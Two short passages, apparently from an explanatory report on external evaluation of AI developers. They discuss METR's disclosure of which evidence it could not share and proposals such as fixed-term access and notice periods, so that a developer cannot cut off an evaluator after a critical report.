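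A statement of what a developer withheld is most useful when it is specific. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss in its study of Anthropic's research, so readers could see which conclusions rested on hidden material. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted, and no statement can show readers what they would have learned from the missing evidence.

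None of these four remedies stops a developer from ending an evaluator's access after a critical report. Kokotajlo told NPR that only a law that requires evaluations and sets their extent would change the balance of power. Even under the FRONTIER Act's licensing system, the developer would choose its evaluator. In the meantime, a developer could agree to give an evaluator access for a fixed term, promise several months' notice before ending it, and publish its reason for doing so. The evaluator could then finish an unfavourable report before losing access, and other evaluators would know why the access ended.
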